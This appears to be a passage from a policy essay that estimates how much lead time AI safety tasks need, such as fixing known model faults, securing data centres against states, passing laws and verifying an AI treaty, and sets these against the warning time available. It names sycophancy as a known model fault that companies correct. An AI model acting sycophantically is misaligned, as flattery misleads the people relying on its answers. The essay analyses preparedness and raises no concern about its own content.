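| New START, its successor | Talks begin, May 2009 | Inspections begin, April 2011 | 23 months |

The New START negotiators could begin with inspection methods that both countries had used for 15 years. They also had an easier political task than their predecessors, who negotiated START through some of the worst years of the Cold War and saw the Soviet Union break up before the treaty came into force. The comparison probably exaggerates how much time experience saves, but negotiators of a first AI treaty would have neither advantage.

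Baker thinks governments could verify compliance with rules on AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips, if they prepare. Engineers would need an affordable way to check what chips are doing without revealing a company's secrets. Governments would also need to set up a small inspection system early, with the legal powers to expand it quickly.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that other trained experts can check, but nobody has a comparable way to tell in advance whether an AI system will do harm. This is a serious objection to a treaty that bans unsafe models, but a weaker one to a treaty that limits computing power. The limit would be far easier to verify because inspectors can count chips much as they count missiles.

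### The tasks compared

The table applies the duration part of the test to six areas of AI safety. Alignment and company security have two rows each because their answers depend heavily on the kind of work or on what people have already prepared. Times are in months. The two warning times are illustrative, and so is every slack figure, because each depends on at least one illustrative number.

| Task | M | S | Slack, W = 12 | Slack, W = 36 |
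|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment: correcting known faults that have reliable tests | 1 (illustrative) | 3 (illustrative) | 8 | 32 |
| Alignment: developing new theory | 10 (illustrative) | 60 (illustrative) | −58 | −34 |
| Company security against states, starting from nothing | 6 (illustrative) | 36 (illustrative) | −30 | −6 |
| Company security against states, with everything ready to switch on | 0 (illustrative) | 6 (illustrative, from the Task Force's target) | 6 | 30 |
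| Domestic law, including a first round of audits | 22 (measured in New York) | 6 (illustrative) | −16 | 8 |
| International verification | 23 (measured for New START) | 24 (illustrative) | −35 | −11 |
| Trained staff who can supervise others | 7 (measured at MATS) | 36 (illustrative) | −31 | −7 |
| Evaluation standards | 13 (measured for Britain's AI testing team) | 12 (illustrative) | −13 | 11 |

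With a year's warning, the work in only two rows could wait, and both depend on people having already written the tests or built the secure data centre. With three years' warning, an American state law and a set of evaluation standards could also wait, but a European law that took 79 months could not.

Each measured figure comes from a single case. New START is an optimistic model for a first AI treaty, and NIST's slow progress suggests that 12 months may be too short to agree on evaluation standards. The table also assumes that engineers start work on verification equipment only after the treaty is in force. If they did all that work during the talks, the two stages together would take 24 months instead of 47, and a three-year warning would leave 12 months to spare.

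### Correcting known faults can wait

Suppose a company gets a year's warning and wants to correct faults it already knows how to test for, such as sycophancy. It needs a month to move engineers from other projects. Anthropic's agents took at most 48 hours to correct each fault in small models, but a large model takes longer to retrain, so the table lists three months, which leaves time for several rounds of retraining. The slack is 12 − 1 − 3 = 8 months.

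The company also needs enough people to check the results. If there are 1,000 faults and an expert needs ten working days to check each correction, the checking takes 10,000 working days. The 11 months after mobilisation contain about 230 working days, so 44 experts could finish in time. A leading AI company could probably find that many, and the job would then pass both parts of the test.

The answer changes if the faults are unfamiliar. The AI researcher in the earlier example needed 12 months of testing and retraining, which would make the slack 12 − 1 − 12 = −1 month.

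### Security against a foreign state cannot wait

Now suppose the company gets three years' warning but has prepared no defence against a foreign state. It needs six months to approve a budget and sign contracts. Chip-makers then take 24 months to design chips with the right protections, while builders spend 18 months on the data centre. Technicians need another six months to install the chips, and friendly hackers need six months to attack the finished centre and help fix the weaknesses they find. These figures are illustrative.

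The longest chain of steps includes the chips and takes 24 + 6 + 6 = 36 months. The slack is 36 − 6 − 36 = −6 months, so the chip-makers must have done six months of their work before the company's new money arrives. Getting further ahead on the chips wouldn't shorten the project, because the building would then be the slowest part. To finish even sooner, the company would have to start both the chips and the building early.

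With only a year's warning, six months would remain after the contracts were signed. That is just enough for the final tests, so the building would already have to be standing with the chips inside. A company is unlikely to pay for that on the chance that a warning comes, which is a good argument for having the government build some secure centres first, as Nevo proposes.

### How people get the answer wrong

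People often judge all of AI safety by the part they know best. Someone who works on alignment theory may think the work needs years more than remain and conclude that all safety work is late, while someone who corrects known faults may expect to finish with months to spare and conclude that none of it is urgent. Both could be right about their own work. The sceptic makes a similar mistake by deciding when all other safety work should start on the basis of alignment alone. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a short summary of MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, warns against being a "single-issue voter on AI".

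Some people correctly judge that a task can wait but forget that it needs preparation. If a ministry takes nine months to approve an AI system for its staff and crunch time lasts a year, officials will have its help for only the last three months. Writing the approval rules early takes little effort compared with losing those nine months. Cotra plans for a large increase in AI labour at crunch time, but she thinks people should use AI for safety work as soon as it becomes useful, partly so that they know how to use much more of it later.

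It is also easy to call one's own work urgent. The Task Force, which exists to prepare for level 5, says that preparation must start now. Researchers and grantmakers have similar reasons to stress the tasks they chose. They may still be right, since people who think something is urgent tend to work on it. But a funder should ask which step has to come first, how long it took last time, and whether anyone without a stake in the project agrees.

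It is a good sign when people name parts of their own field that can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse do this with nanotechnology. Thiergart and colleagues limit their first draft to protections that take years to plan, and leave many other necessary protections for later versions.
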